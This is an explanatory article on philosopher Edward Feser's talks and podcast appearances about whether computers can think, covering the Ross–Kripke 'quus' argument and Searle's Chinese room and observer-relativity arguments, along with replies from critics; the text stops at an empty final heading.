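# Edward Feser's interviews and podcast appearances on artificial intelligence and the mind

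## Who is Edward Feser, and where has he spoken about minds and machines?

Edward Feser is an American Catholic philosopher who teaches at Pasadena City College, a public two-year college in California. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and has also taught at Loyola Marymount University, according to the notice for his 2018 Rome lecture, *The Immateriality of the Intellect*. He is a Thomist, a philosopher who works within the thought of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built on Aristotle. His earlier books include an introduction to the philosophy of mind (2005), an attack on the New Atheists called *The Last Superstition* (2008) and *Five Proofs of the Existence of God* (2017). He treats the mind at length in *Immortal Souls: A Treatise on Human Nature* (2024). On his blog, Feser (2024) quoted a review by the philosopher Sam Nicholson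 that lists personal identity, free will, phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience) and artificial intelligence among the book's topics.

Feser holds that computers do not think, because thinking, in the strict sense, is not a material process and computers are entirely material. This is a much stronger claim than the common complaint that today's programs are not good enough yet, and it rests on an old view of the mind.

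### Thinking and feeling

Aristotle sorted living things by what they can do. Plants feed, grow and reproduce. Animals also perceive and feel, and many remember things and picture them when they are absent. Thomists call the capacity to perceive and feel sentience. Human beings also have intellect, the power to grasp general concepts, form judgments and reason from one judgment to another.

Aquinas took over this scheme along with a claim about organs. Seeing needs eyes. Imagining, on his account, needs the brain. Grasping a concept is the activity of no organ whatever, and this is what Thomists mean by the immateriality of the intellect. (They do not mean that brain damage leaves thought untouched. Aquinas held that the human intellect gets its raw material from the senses and the imagination, so an injury there will disrupt thinking too.)

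Thomists distinguish thought from imagination. Picturing a triangle means picturing a particular triangle, while the concept covers all triangles, and only the concept belongs to the intellect. On this view, a dog that sees its owner, remembers the park and hurts when someone steps on its paw is conscious but does not think. Aquinas also believed in the opposite case, angels, which have intellects but no bodies and therefore no sensations. So in this philosophy, whether something thinks and whether it is conscious are separate questions.

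This sets Feser apart from much of the present debate about AI, in which many people take consciousness to be the hard part. In June 2018 he gave a keynote lecture to a society of Catholic scientists, and an episode of another podcast, *Ed Feser's Keynote at SCS* (2018), summarised it a few weeks later. By that account, he began by remarking that philosophers of mind give less attention to rationality than to consciousness and intentionality (the way a thought is *about* something). Contemporary philosophers mostly seem to find those two harder to explain. Ancient and medieval philosophers probably saw rationality as the clearest sign that the human mind is more than a physical mechanism, and Feser aimed to bring that view back into the mainstream.

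If sensation is a bodily activity, the immateriality of the intellect is not by itself a reason to deny that a machine could feel. A Thomist who denies this needs a further argument, such as that only living things have sensations and an assembled device is not alive. The published descriptions of Feser's talks and interviews do not mention machine sentience, and the summary of his 2018 keynote is entirely about rationality.

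Some of Feser's readers have argued about whether the line between intellect and sentience can be tested. When Feser (2018) announced in *Immateriality in Rome* that a video of the Rome lecture was online, one commenter brought up a pair of conjoined twins from British Columbia who share part of their brains. The commenter had argued that if the twins can read each other's thoughts, a Thomist cannot explain it. Another reader answered that the twins might share only mental images, which are bodily on any Thomist account, and would still have to work out what the images mean, as a listener does with speech. He proposed an experiment in which one twin silently picks a meaning for the word "triangle" (the figure, say, or a Japanese pop band) and passes along only the look of the written word. If the other twin could reliably name the meaning, he said, the Thomist account would be refuted.

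The first commenter liked the experiment but objected that a Thomist could attribute any success to extra images leaking across, which would make the theory unfalsifiable. Another reader replied that the theory rests on philosophical arguments and stands or falls with them. The reply isn't Feser's own, but it describes the kind of case he makes. He starts from what concepts are and uses no benchmark results or brain scans as premises, so a critic has to challenge the philosophy.

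### Where he has talked about it

Feser has been making that case aloud since at least 2018, mostly to Catholic or otherwise sympathetic audiences and usually as part of a defence of the soul. He discusses computers less often than one might expect.

Feser discusses minds and machines directly in two conversations. The first is Mind Matters' *Edward Feser on Neurobabble and Remembering the Right Questions*, a short podcast episode from August 2019 with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor. Its time-stamped notes include the heading "Is the mind a computation? Can computers think?", followed by the philosopher John Searle's view that computers are artifacts and not natural objects. The second is *John Searle's Minds and Machines (ft. Edward Feser)*, from January 2026, in which R. R. Reno, editor of the religious journal First Things, discusses Feser's essay "The Common Sense of John Searle" with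 him. The evidence for this episode's subject is mainly its title, because First Things' one-sentence description gives none of the argument.

Two more appearances touch on computers, though it is unclear how much. The notice for the Rome lecture includes the question "To what extent is the mind like a computer?", so the comparison presumably came up, though the lecture was mainly about Aquinas's argument about the soul. The other is a three-hour interview with Matt Fradd on his Catholic show. The episode description of Pints With Aquinas' *The Papacy, The Death Penalty, and Why Atheism Fails* (2024) covers Feser's career and books but not AI. However, Feser (2024), in *Full interview on Pints with Aquinas*, lists artificial intelligence among the topics they discussed. Neither his post nor the show's description includes what he argued about it.

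The remaining appearances are about the soul or the intellect in general. The 2018 keynote was titled "Arguments for the Immateriality of the Mind" in the programme of the Society of Catholic Scientists (2018). Other speakers discussed machines that weekend. Peter Koellner of Harvard spoke the same afternoon on whether the mind can be mechanized, and on the Sunday Craig Lent of Notre Dame gave a talk subtitled "Are You a Machine?". Feser (2024), *Do You Have An Immortal Soul?*, is a lecture given at West Point, the United States Military Academy, for the Thomistic Institute, a Dominican body that organises talks on university campuses. The episode page of the Classical Theism Podcast (2025) lists as topics what mind and intellect are, whether any non-human animal plausibly has an intellect, and how to argue for immortality without appealing to revelation. In *What is classical theism?*, Feser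 (2023) mentioned an earlier conversation with the same host, John DeRosa. It was mainly about God, but the book on the soul, which Feser was still writing, also came up.

These general talks still matter for AI because if thought cannot be the activity of any material thing, it cannot be the activity of a computer. This follows even if Feser never mentions computers, but it is an inference from his argument and should not be presented as a quotation.

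| Date | Outlet and host | Length | Stated subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | Society of Catholic Scientists, keynote | One-hour slot | Arguments for the immateriality of the mind | Video; a summary on another podcast |
| 1 December 2018 | Conference at the Angelicum, Rome (Feser) | 53 min | Immateriality of the intellect; how far the mind resembles a computer | Video, audio |
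| 15 August 2019 | Mind Matters, Michael Egnor | 21 min | Neuroscience, abstract thought, whether computers think, free will | Audio, time-stamped notes, partial transcript |
| 25 January 2024 (released 24 June) | Thomistic Institute at West Point (Feser) | 57 min | Whether human beings have an immortal soul | Audio |
| 8 December 2024 (on YouTube some days earlier) | Pints With Aquinas, episode 498, Matt Fradd | 3 h 5 min | The Church, politics, atheism; AI by Feser's own account | Video, audio, chapter list |
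| 29 March 2025 | Classical Theism Podcast, John DeRosa | – | Mind, intellect, animals, immortality | Audio, short description |
| 2 January 2026 | First Things, R. R. Reno | 50 min | Feser's essay on John Searle | Audio, one-sentence description |

There are probably other appearances, especially from 2026. Feser lectures a lot, often on subjects far from this one. Feser's *Academic conferences, colloquia, and workshops* lists a January 2019 visit to Oxford, where he spoke on the nature of God and on cooperation with sins against prudence and chastity.

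### What an episode can hold

Feser had the most room to develop an argument in his lectures. His hour-long keynote to the Society of Catholic Scientists gave him time to state a premise, defend it and answer an objection or two, and the podcast summary of the talk shows a step-by-step argument, which he borrowed from the philosopher James Ross. The conference's theme was whether a purely materialist view can account for the human mind, and the other speakers included several physicists, so some of his listeners had a professional stake in an argument about the limits of physical explanation.

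The Mind Matters episode spends about five minutes on whether the mind is a computation, whether computers can think and what Searle had to say. The heading about computers starts at 7:10, and the next topic, "neurobabble" (loose philosophical talk dressed up as neuroscience), starts at 12:15. That is enough time for a thesis and an illustration, but hardly enough for replies to critics. The setting did not call for many replies, and listeners won't hear a convinced materialist push back. The episode's publisher, the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, states its purpose as educating people about AI in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and the episode notes praise Feser's "piercing critique".

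The Pints With Aquinas interview, *The Papacy, The Death Penalty, and Why Atheism Fails* (2024), is by far the longest, but it covers so many subjects that its length is a poor guide to how much of it concerns AI. Its YouTube chapter list has seventeen entries, and most of the first hour and a half is about popes, heresy and church reform. The "Thinking/Reasoning" chapter, which lasts just under eleven minutes, would be the natural place for a discussion of AI, but no chapter title mentions the subject, and the exchange could as easily have come up elsewhere.

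Feser seems to prefer writing for careful work. One reader, commenting on his announcement of that interview, took for granted that he "often" prefers writing because it allows a more thorough treatment, but asked him to make more videos anyway. Another said that the combative tone of some of his articles disappears when he speaks. Neither remark is strong evidence, but both fit with his having published a large treatise on the soul and with his interviews, which tend to follow something he has written. Reno and, in 2023, DeRosa each invited him to discuss an essay.

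Feser's only interview about computers with even a partial published transcript is from August 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most of the public to large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text). His conversations with Fradd and Reno came after that release, but they are available mainly as recordings with sparse descriptions. He also wrote a blog post about human-level AI in 2026, so his view of the newer systems is easier to document from his writing than from his interviews.

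## Why does he say that matter cannot think in concepts?

Feser gave the simplest version of his argument in the 2019 podcast with Michael Egnor, and it took him less than four minutes. Egnor asked whether abstract thought could have an entirely material basis. Feser said no, and the transcript in Mind Matters' *A simple triangle can disprove materialism* gives his reasons, which amount to this:

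1. The concept of a triangle applies to every possible triangle.
2. Anything in the brain is one particular thing.
3. So the concept of a triangle is not anything in the brain.

The claim about concepts comes from the definition of a triangle. Someone who understands "a closed plane figure with three straight sides" understands something true of triangles in ink or sand, three sticks arranged in a triangle, the side of a pyramid, and triangles nobody will ever draw.

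To support the claim about the brain, Feser imagined that whenever people think about triangles in general, their neurons fire in a pattern that traces out a triangle. He said that this is far too crude and that nobody believes it, but that it would be the closest match between a concept and a brain event that his opponents could hope for. It would still fail, he argued, because the pattern would be one particular triangle inside one person's head, "roughly whitish, greyish, reddish" and without a right angle. The concept has no colour, and it covers right-angled triangles too.

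But a symbol doesn't have to resemble what it stands for. The word "triangle" in a geometry book is a particular patch of ink that doesn't have three sides, yet it applies to every possible triangle. A materialist can say that some pattern in the brain stands for triangles in the same way. So the triangular firing pattern isn't the best case for materialism, and Feser may have confused a representation with the thing it represents.

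The philosopher Robert Pasnau made a similar complaint about one of Aquinas's arguments, which he said commits a "content fallacy". If Bob is thinking about a red sports car, it doesn't follow that Bob's thought is red. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) replied that Aquinas argues differently. In Feser's reading, the things we think about have a feature that nothing material can have, our thoughts have it too, and so our thoughts are immaterial. For Aquinas the feature is universality, since a thought about circles applies to all circles.

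That reasoning is valid, but the printed word "circle" also applies to all circles, even though it is made of ink. Feser has to add that the ink has no meaning of its own, only the meaning it gets from people who use the word. This requires another argument about what gives a symbol one meaning and not another, which is not in the podcast transcript.

Feser had made the missing argument long before 2019. In a short version of the triangle argument for the group blog What's Wrong with the World (2008), he added that material symbols are always somewhat vague or open to rival interpretations, and he credited James Ross. The 2013 article uses a similar firing-pattern example, with a circle in place of the triangle. Feser objects that the pattern would be one particular circle, and that it would be an imperfect one, so nothing physical about it would make it a circle rather than an oval or a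 thousand-sided figure. He gave Egnor's listeners only the first objection.

### Adding and "quadding"

Ross taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that some of our thinking is exact in a way that no physical process can be. Feser's 2013 article defends the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Formal thinking has determinate content.
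2. No physical process has determinate content.
3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

Formal thinking means mathematics and logic, such as adding, squaring, or inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Content is determinate if there is a fact about which of several possible meanings it has. Feser (2017) warns in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* that this sense of "determinate" has nothing to do with free will or quantum mechanics. Ross thought all thinking is determinate, but he found this easiest to show with sums and proofs.

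The case against matter relies on an example that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a rule that he named "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If nobody has ever typed a number as high as 57 into a calculator, everything it has done so far fits both rules.

| Numbers typed in | Addition gives | Quus gives |
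|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If typing in 68 and 57 gives 125, that rules out this version of quus, but another version starts to differ from addition at some higher number. Feser suggests 3,998,702. Ross put the point of difference beyond the expected life of the universe, so that no possible test would reach it.

A 5 on the screen doesn't settle whether the calculator is adding either. It might be quadding correctly, or it might be adding with a fault. To tell which, you would need to know what rule it should be following, which is what you were trying to find out. You could ask the programmer, but then the answer comes from the programmer's mind and not from anything physical in the machine. Ross concluded that the machine only simulates adding, and "adds the way puppets walk".

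Kripke's imaginary sceptic then points out that your own past sums fit some version of quus as well as they fit addition. Remembering that you told yourself "I mean plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by "plus". The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything.

Ross and Feser agree that the sceptic would be right if the physical facts were all the facts. But they argue that people do add, so the physical facts can't be all the facts. Inner speech and mental pictures are as ambiguous as written marks, but this isn't a problem for Feser because Thomists count them as bodily anyway.

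Feser also presented this version in his 2018 lecture to the Catholic scientists. According to *Ed Feser's Keynote at SCS*, he argued that formal thought can have exact, unambiguous content but material signs and processes never do, so formal thought must use some element that doesn't depend on material signs. This conclusion still allows the brain to take part in thinking, as Feser believes it normally does. The podcast's hosts discussed arithmetical symbols outside one's own experience, the difficulty of translating ancient languages such as Linear A (an undeciphered script from Crete), and the absurdity of not knowing what one is thinking about. They mixed Feser's points with their own, so it is unclear which of these he used.

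The argument is also central to his case about the intellect in *Immortal Souls*. In *Boczar on Immortal Souls*, Feser (2024) quotes a review by the philosopher Jack Boczar, who considers the modified version of Ross's argument the most powerful in the book and also recommends a separate argument from the intellect's simplicity. *A robust philosophical defense of the immortality of the soul* (2024), a review in Catholic World Report, highlights Feser's view that physics can't explain thoughts with determinate content or formally exact reasoning, such as a geometric proof.

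Religion & Liberty's *We Are More Than We Think*, another review, explains the idea with a triangle on a whiteboard. It could stand for a pyramid, a slice of pizza, a wizard's hat or triangles in general. The chemistry of the ink doesn't determine which, and adding a caption wouldn't help, because the caption would also be just ink. This example is much better than the podcast's triangle because it relies on the fact that nothing in the drawing settles what it is about, rather than on the drawing being a particular thing.

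### Do people really add?

One way to resist the argument is to deny that human thought is determinate. On this view, people only approximate adding, much as a real door only approximates a perfect rectangle. Feser lists Daniel Dennett and Bernard Williams among the philosophers who essentially accept this. Ross called the losses "astronomical", and Feser explains what they are. If nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then no argument is valid, including the arguments for materialism, and the natural sciences lose the mathematics they depend on. Worse, to deny that people add, you have to know exactly what adding would be, and knowing that is itself a determinate thought.

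The philosopher Peter Dillard thinks a materialist needs less than Ross and Feser claim. He criticised Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) and answered Feser's defence of Ross in 2014. One of his suggestions, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that you count as adding as long as your answers don't strike other people as bizarre.

Feser replied with examples from teaching logic. Beginners find this valid argument very odd: either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue, 2 + 2 is not 5, so the sky is blue. Many of them will accept that if it is raining the streets are wet, the streets are wet, so it is raining, but that argument is invalid and would stay invalid even if every logician came to like it. A puzzled look also needs interpreting, just as a word does.

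These are good replies to anyone who says that meaning is only agreement. But a materialist can accept that people really do add, and say that brains do the adding. The argument then depends on whether physical facts could ever determine a meaning.

### Could physical facts fix a meaning?

Dillard's main objection is that the quus example shows only a limit on what observers can know. We may be unable to tell from a person's behaviour, or even from the brain, which rule the person is following, but there may still be a fact about it. In the 2014 article, which Feser quotes, Dillard compares this with cell division. He imagines "schmitosis", which is identical to mitosis for a large number of divisions and then yields nuclei with entirely different chromosomes. A cell's divisions so far fit both processes, yet nobody would conclude that there is no fact about what the cell is doing, or that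 cell division is immaterial.

Feser answered that a dividing cell doesn't mean anything, so it has no meaning that could be indeterminate. He had already pointed out in 2013 that Kripke intended more than a point about ignorance, since Kripke held that even an all-knowing God could find no fact that made "plus" mean addition. The reply about cells is fair, but Kripke's remark about God mostly restates the claim that Dillard doubts.

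A newer example helps Feser more. In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) discusses a very simple circuit that the computer scientist Edward Stabler devised to try to refute Kripke. Voltage pulses go in at one end of a conductor and the same number come out at the other. Stabler said that the circuit computes the identity rule, which returns whatever number you give it. Suppose that the circuit can't carry more than ten pulses, so nothing comes out when eleven or more go in. You could describe it as a limited device for identity, or as a flawless device for "quidentity", a rule that returns the same number up to ten and zero for anything higher.

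Even an engineer who knew every physical fact about the copper and could predict every output would have no physical reason to call the silence after ten pulses a mistake. According to Ramos-Díaz, appealing to "normal operation" won't help, because what counts as normal depends on which rule the device is following.

A brain, unlike a piece of wire, has a rich history, and many materialists try to explain meaning through that history. A brain state might mean *triangle*, for example, because triangles typically cause it. Feser borrows a reply from the philosopher John Haldane. Every triangle is also a trilateral, a figure with three sides, so anything that triangles cause, trilaterals cause too. Yet the two concepts differ, and it takes some geometry to see that they always apply to the same figures. The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings might together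 contain enough information to fix a meaning. Feser answers that this only gives us a larger physical system with the same problem, because we can ask whether the brain and the whole physical universe together are malfunctioning, just as we can ask whether a calculator is adding or malfunctioning.

The triangle and trilateral example works well against a simple causal theory. A materialist could still tell the two concepts apart by their connections inside the head, since one is tied to counting corners and the other to counting sides. Feser's criticism of the philosopher Paul Churchland suggests how Feser would respond. Churchland supposes that the brain contains something like maps of the world. Feser points out that nothing about the lines on a road map makes an inch stand for one mile rather than ten, and that a legend is just more marks. On this view, connections between brain states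 would also be just more marks.

Feser argues that evolution does not determine what a brain state is about, even though a state that evolved for some purpose can fail at it. He uses Hilary Putnam's example of dogs that evolved a certain brain state because it helped them get meat. Such a dog would be equally satisfied and nourished by tinned meat, or by vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same. Natural selection favored success at feeding, whatever the state was supposedly about, so nothing in the evolutionary story makes it about meat in particular.

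This is convincing about dogs, but less so about arithmetic. People teach each other rules, correct each other's sums and build bridges that fall down when the sums are wrong, so a theory of function has far more facts to draw on than it does with dogs. Feser could reply that people have only ever made a finite number of corrections, which still fit some version of quus. That reply works only if the materialist can appeal to nothing but past performance.

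Feser's own philosophy also attributes more to matter than most materialists do. As an Aristotelian, he thinks that natural things have built-in goals, as a match is directed toward producing flame. A reader who commented on the 2017 post argued that Feser's case refutes only theories that reduce the mind to behaviour or model it on a computer, since a brain might have built-in goals that make it true that it is adding. Someone replied that no materialist can believe in such goals, but this doesn't help Feser much, because he thinks that dogs and trees have them and are entirely material.

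Dillard had raised much the same problem, using the match as his example, and Feser gave two answers. The first is that something can be directed at a thing without being exact, as an ambiguous word points to a certain range of meanings without settling on one. The second is that material things only approximate the pure forms that mathematicians define, because a form in matter always has the limits and imperfections of a particular thing. This may persuade someone who already accepts Aristotle's account of form, but a materialist will think it only restates the claim that matter can't be exact.

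### Would an immaterial thought do any better?

If a brain state can't determine whether you mean *plus* or *quus*, it is hard to see why a state of some immaterial power could. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state that can't be explained in other terms. He thought this idea "desperate", because a state in a finite mind would somehow have to determine the answers to infinitely many sums.

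Feser replies with a distinction from medieval and later Scholastic logic between two kinds of sign. Smoke is a sign of fire, and a striped pole is the sign of a barber's shop, but each also has physical properties, which you can describe fully and still ask what the thing means. A concept, on this account, has no nature apart from being about what it is about, so the sceptic cannot separate the thought from its meaning. Feser also argues that some signs must be of this kind, because if every sign got its meaning from other signs, as a word does in a dictionary, the explanation would never end.

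The dictionary argument is a good reason to think that interpretation stops somewhere. It doesn't explain how a mind comes to have thoughts of this kind, and Feser accepts some mystery there, which he thinks is far better than incoherence. A materialist could say that interpretation stops in the brain, because nobody has to read a brain state for it to have its effects. On Feser's account that can't be right, because a firing pattern has a voltage and a location whatever it means, and so we can always ask what it means.

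## Why does he say that computers do not think?

On Michael Egnor's podcast in 2019, Feser turned from triangles to computers and spent most of that passage on John Searle's view that computers are artifacts, things whose parts serve a purpose that makers or users impose. The Mind Matters notes make clear that he chose this argument rather than Searle's most famous one. Feser's exact words about Searle exist only in the audio, because the transcript that Mind Matters printed ends at 7:32, before Searle comes up.

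Feser discussed Searle again in January 2026, in a First Things conversation with R. R. Reno about his essay on the philosopher. The essay, *The Common Sense of John Searle*, is an appreciation of Searle, who died in September 2025. It presents two arguments about computers and is a good guide to Feser's view of them, though not to what he said in the conversation. The arguments are against different claims, so one could fail even if the other succeeds.

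### The Chinese room

Alan Turing proposed that if nobody can tell a machine's answers from a person's, we have every reason to call the machine intelligent. Searle replied in 1980 by imagining himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People pass him written questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to send back, based only on their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

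The argument relies on the difference between syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) and semantics (what the symbols mean). As Searle put it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

In his 1980 paper, Searle also answered several objections. One, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

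This answer isn't decisive. If you ask the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no, but if you ask him in Chinese, he writes symbols that mean yes. A defender of the systems reply can say that there are now two subjects in one head, and that the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other subject fails too. That sounds absurd, and Searle thought it was, but he needs a further reason why following rules could never amount to understanding. Feser has one in his argument that no arrangement of matter has a single definite meaning.

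The robot reply is to give the computer cameras and motors, so that its symbols are connected with the things they stand for. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are all just shapes. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the original claim that the program alone is enough for thinking.

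*Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a critique on a personal website, makes much the same objection to Feser. According to the critique, meaning is just the association of one thing with another, and the chain of associations starts from sense impressions. Feser would presumably reply as he did to Leftow's appeal to the brain's surroundings.

In his essay, Feser calls the Chinese room "much-debated" and sides with Searle without discussing the debate. He agrees that a good performance doesn't show that anything is thinking, and Feser (2026) has since objected to a definition of general intelligence based on performing cognitive tasks.

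### What makes something a computer?

In the Chinese room, Searle took for granted that a computer really does manipulate symbols. About ten years later he decided that he had conceded too much. His new argument goes roughly like this:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Someone has to use it or treat it as one.
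3. So nothing is a computer because of its physics alone.
4. So saying that the brain is a computer can't explain the mind, because the brain would be a computer only if some mind treated it as one.

Searle calls such features observer-relative. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it that way. Likewise, if you open a laptop you will find voltages but no 0s and 1s, because engineers chose which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1. They could have used water in pipes instead. Searle's opponents had themselves suggested that a computer could be made from cats and cheese, or from pigeons trained to peck in the right order. Searle pointed out that nobody talks of making a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect.

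In the essay, Feser argues that something is computer hardware only in relation to people who count it as hardware, just as something is a chair only in relation to people who count it as a chair. He concludes that explaining the mind by calling the brain hardware "puts the cart before the horse," because the brain could be hardware only if there were already minds to count it as such.

One could say that some part of the brain reads the symbols. Searle called this the homunculus fallacy, after the little man in the head who would have to do the reading. Daniel Dennett thought that you could get rid of the little man in stages. A machine that multiplies six by eight, for example, does it by repeated addition. It adds by converting the numbers to binary, and at the lowest level there are only switches that flip between 0 and 1, which takes no intelligence. Searle replied that you still need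 someone for whom the switch positions *are* 0 and 1.

Feser thinks this argument is more fundamental than the Chinese room. But it is about how to explain minds, and it doesn't directly show that computers can't think. A stone on a desk is a paperweight only because someone uses it as one, yet it is heavy whatever anyone thinks. Likewise, a machine might be a *computer* only because we treat it as one, and still have thoughts because of something else about it. To get from "computers are artifacts" to "computers don't think", Feser has to show that nothing else in the machine could amount to thinking.

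### Magic tricks and Tinkertoys

He tried to show this in "Artificial intelligence and magical thinking", a 2019 blog post that Egnor quoted at length in *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* at Mind Matters. Egnor mentioned there that he would soon interview Feser, so the post is probably a fair guide to what they were both thinking about.

Feser starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Such technology may well fool people, he says, but that doesn't make it magic. He thinks that concluding a program is intelligent because it does amazing things is as silly as concluding that the stage magicians Penn and Teller do real magic.

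He then explains that engineers pull off the trick by exploiting a parallel between logical and causal relations. The basic example is a logic gate. In one kind of gate, the output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If we let "high" stand for "true", the gate's output matches the logic of "and". A computer is made of many logic gates connected together.

You can also make the gates out of wooden sticks, as students at MIT did in the 1970s when they built a Tinkertoy machine that played tic-tac-toe. Feser says that, apart from what its designers intended, a Tinkertoy computer is just sticks moving "as stupidly as if they had been tossed down the stairs". He thinks the currents in an electronic computer have no more meaning than those in a toaster. In his view, the intelligence belongs to the designers and users, just as the logic on scratch paper belongs to whoever wrote it.

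The Tinkertoy comparison is the better of the two, because Tinkertoys are less impressive than electronics but can work on the same principle. But a single neuron doesn't look intelligent either. Feser accepts this, since he doesn't think that neurons grasp concepts. Someone who believes that brains do think will conclude only that you can't find thought by examining the individual parts.

The comparison with magic is weaker, because everyone agrees that a conjuring trick is not magic, while people disagree about whether what computers do, on a large enough scale, is thinking. Feser calls a computer a simulation, but some simulations do the real job. Searle noted that he was typing his paper on a machine that simulated a typewriter. We would need to know whether simulated thinking is like simulated typing, which still produces a letter, or like a simulated hurricane, which doesn't blow anything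 down, and we can't learn that from the comparison with magic.

### Does the wiring settle it?

Searle claimed that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in its moving molecules matched the program. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers answered claims like this by arguing that a system carries out a computation only if its causal structure matches that of the computation, including what it *would* do with inputs it never receives. A computer running Wordstar goes into a different state if you press a different key, as the program requires, but the molecules in the wall don't respond to any keys. So the wall isn't running Wordstar, and this is a fact about causes that doesn't depend on who is looking.

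A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on Feser (2017), *Science, computers, and Aristotle*. He suggested that you could find a robot's memory by working out which voltages affect what it does next, without asking the designer.

Searle had already accepted that a tighter definition would probably rule out the wall example. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because someone still has to decide what the states stand for, as with the gate described above.

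| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

With the usual labels the gate computes "and". With the labels swapped it computes "or". The causes are exactly the same either way.

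In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, John Preston says he thinks Searle had a point but chose the wrong word for it. He points out that a chair nobody uses is still a chair, and that a device doesn't stop computing when people stop looking at it. Once someone has assigned 0 and 1 to the device's states, it is an objective fact that it is a computer, just as it is an objective fact that a certain piece of paper is currency. This seems right, and it barely weakens Feser's argument, because the fact still depends on what people did.

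The bigger difficulty is that Feser's opponents don't need the labels. They can say that thought comes from causal organisation, which is the same however we label the gate, and that a machine organised like a brain would think whatever we called its voltages. Searle answers that such an organisation isn't *computation* until someone interprets it, but they can agree with that. Feser then has to fall back on his argument about meaning, in which no causal organisation makes it true that a machine is adding rather than "quadding". In *kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) recommended a version of that argument aimed at computers. He also said that the difficulties Searle and others had raised were fatal to the computer model of the mind.

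### Where Feser parts from Searle

Searle always thought that the mind was natural. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith lectures for the BBC, Searle (1984) said that the behaviour of parts of the brain causes mental processes. On his view, brains think because of their biology, and an artificial device with the same causal powers could think too. He denied that a program could be enough for thought. Feser denies that any material thing, including the brain, can grasp a concept.

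In the *First Things* essay, Feser says the main weakness of Searle's work is its lack of a developed metaphysics. Searle shared his materialist critics' conception of nature and never seriously questioned it. He sounded like another materialist when he stressed that human beings are continuous with the rest of nature, and like a dualist, which he always denied being, when he stressed how different minds are from everything else. A commenter on the 2017 post quotes Feser's account of his conversion, in which Feser says he used to share Searle's naturalism but found that Searle had no plausible positive alternative.

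Feser's view of computers is less simple than the podcast heading suggests. He regards them as artifacts and not natural objects, but in *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016) he argues that scientists who describe nature in terms of information and algorithms are picking out real patterns. He also argues that nobody with a "mechanical" picture of nature, one without built-in forms or goals, can answer Searle. His solution is to bring back Aristotle's formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and final cause, which is the goal it tends toward. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, he warns that having a goal in this sense doesn't mean that something is a designed artifact.

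Goals are relevant to computation because a computation can go wrong. In passages that the website critique quotes, Feser appeals to the programmer's distinction between bugs and features, and to the idea that an algorithm has to lead to an outcome. The programmer's intentions determine what counts as a bug in a laptop, but no engineer's intentions determine what counts as a copying error in a cell. If it really is an error, the cell must have a goal of its own. If natural things have their own goals, some of them could compute without anyone assigning 0s and 1s to them. Feser told his blog readers that anyone who thinks the brain or the genome is a kind of computer is really an Aristotelian, whether they realise it or not.

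The website's author calls this a false dilemma and says that bugs appear only when people impose a view of what a machine should be doing. That is fair about laptops, and Searle would agree, but it is harder to believe about heart failure. Preston's view is a bigger problem for Feser. Preston thinks it is an objective fact that hearts pump blood, even if it isn't a fact of pure physics, and he counts evolutionary functions among an organ's intrinsic properties. If evolution can supply real functions, we can accept them without accepting Aristotle's philosophy. Feser thinks it can't, and he has an unlikely ally in Dennett. In *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Feser (2023) notes that Dennett, who accepted that the physical facts are all the facts, saw no objective fact about what a heart is for.

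The 2016 article doesn't support the idea that laptops think. It seems to imply that a genome could be more truly a computer than a laptop is, because all of the laptop's goals come from outside it. On Feser's view, a brain that computed would not grasp concepts just by computing. In 2023 he still called it a category mistake to think of the mind as a kind of computer, but added that the relationship between Aristotelians and Searle on this subject was "somewhat more complicated" and referred readers to the article.

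### Could a machine feel?

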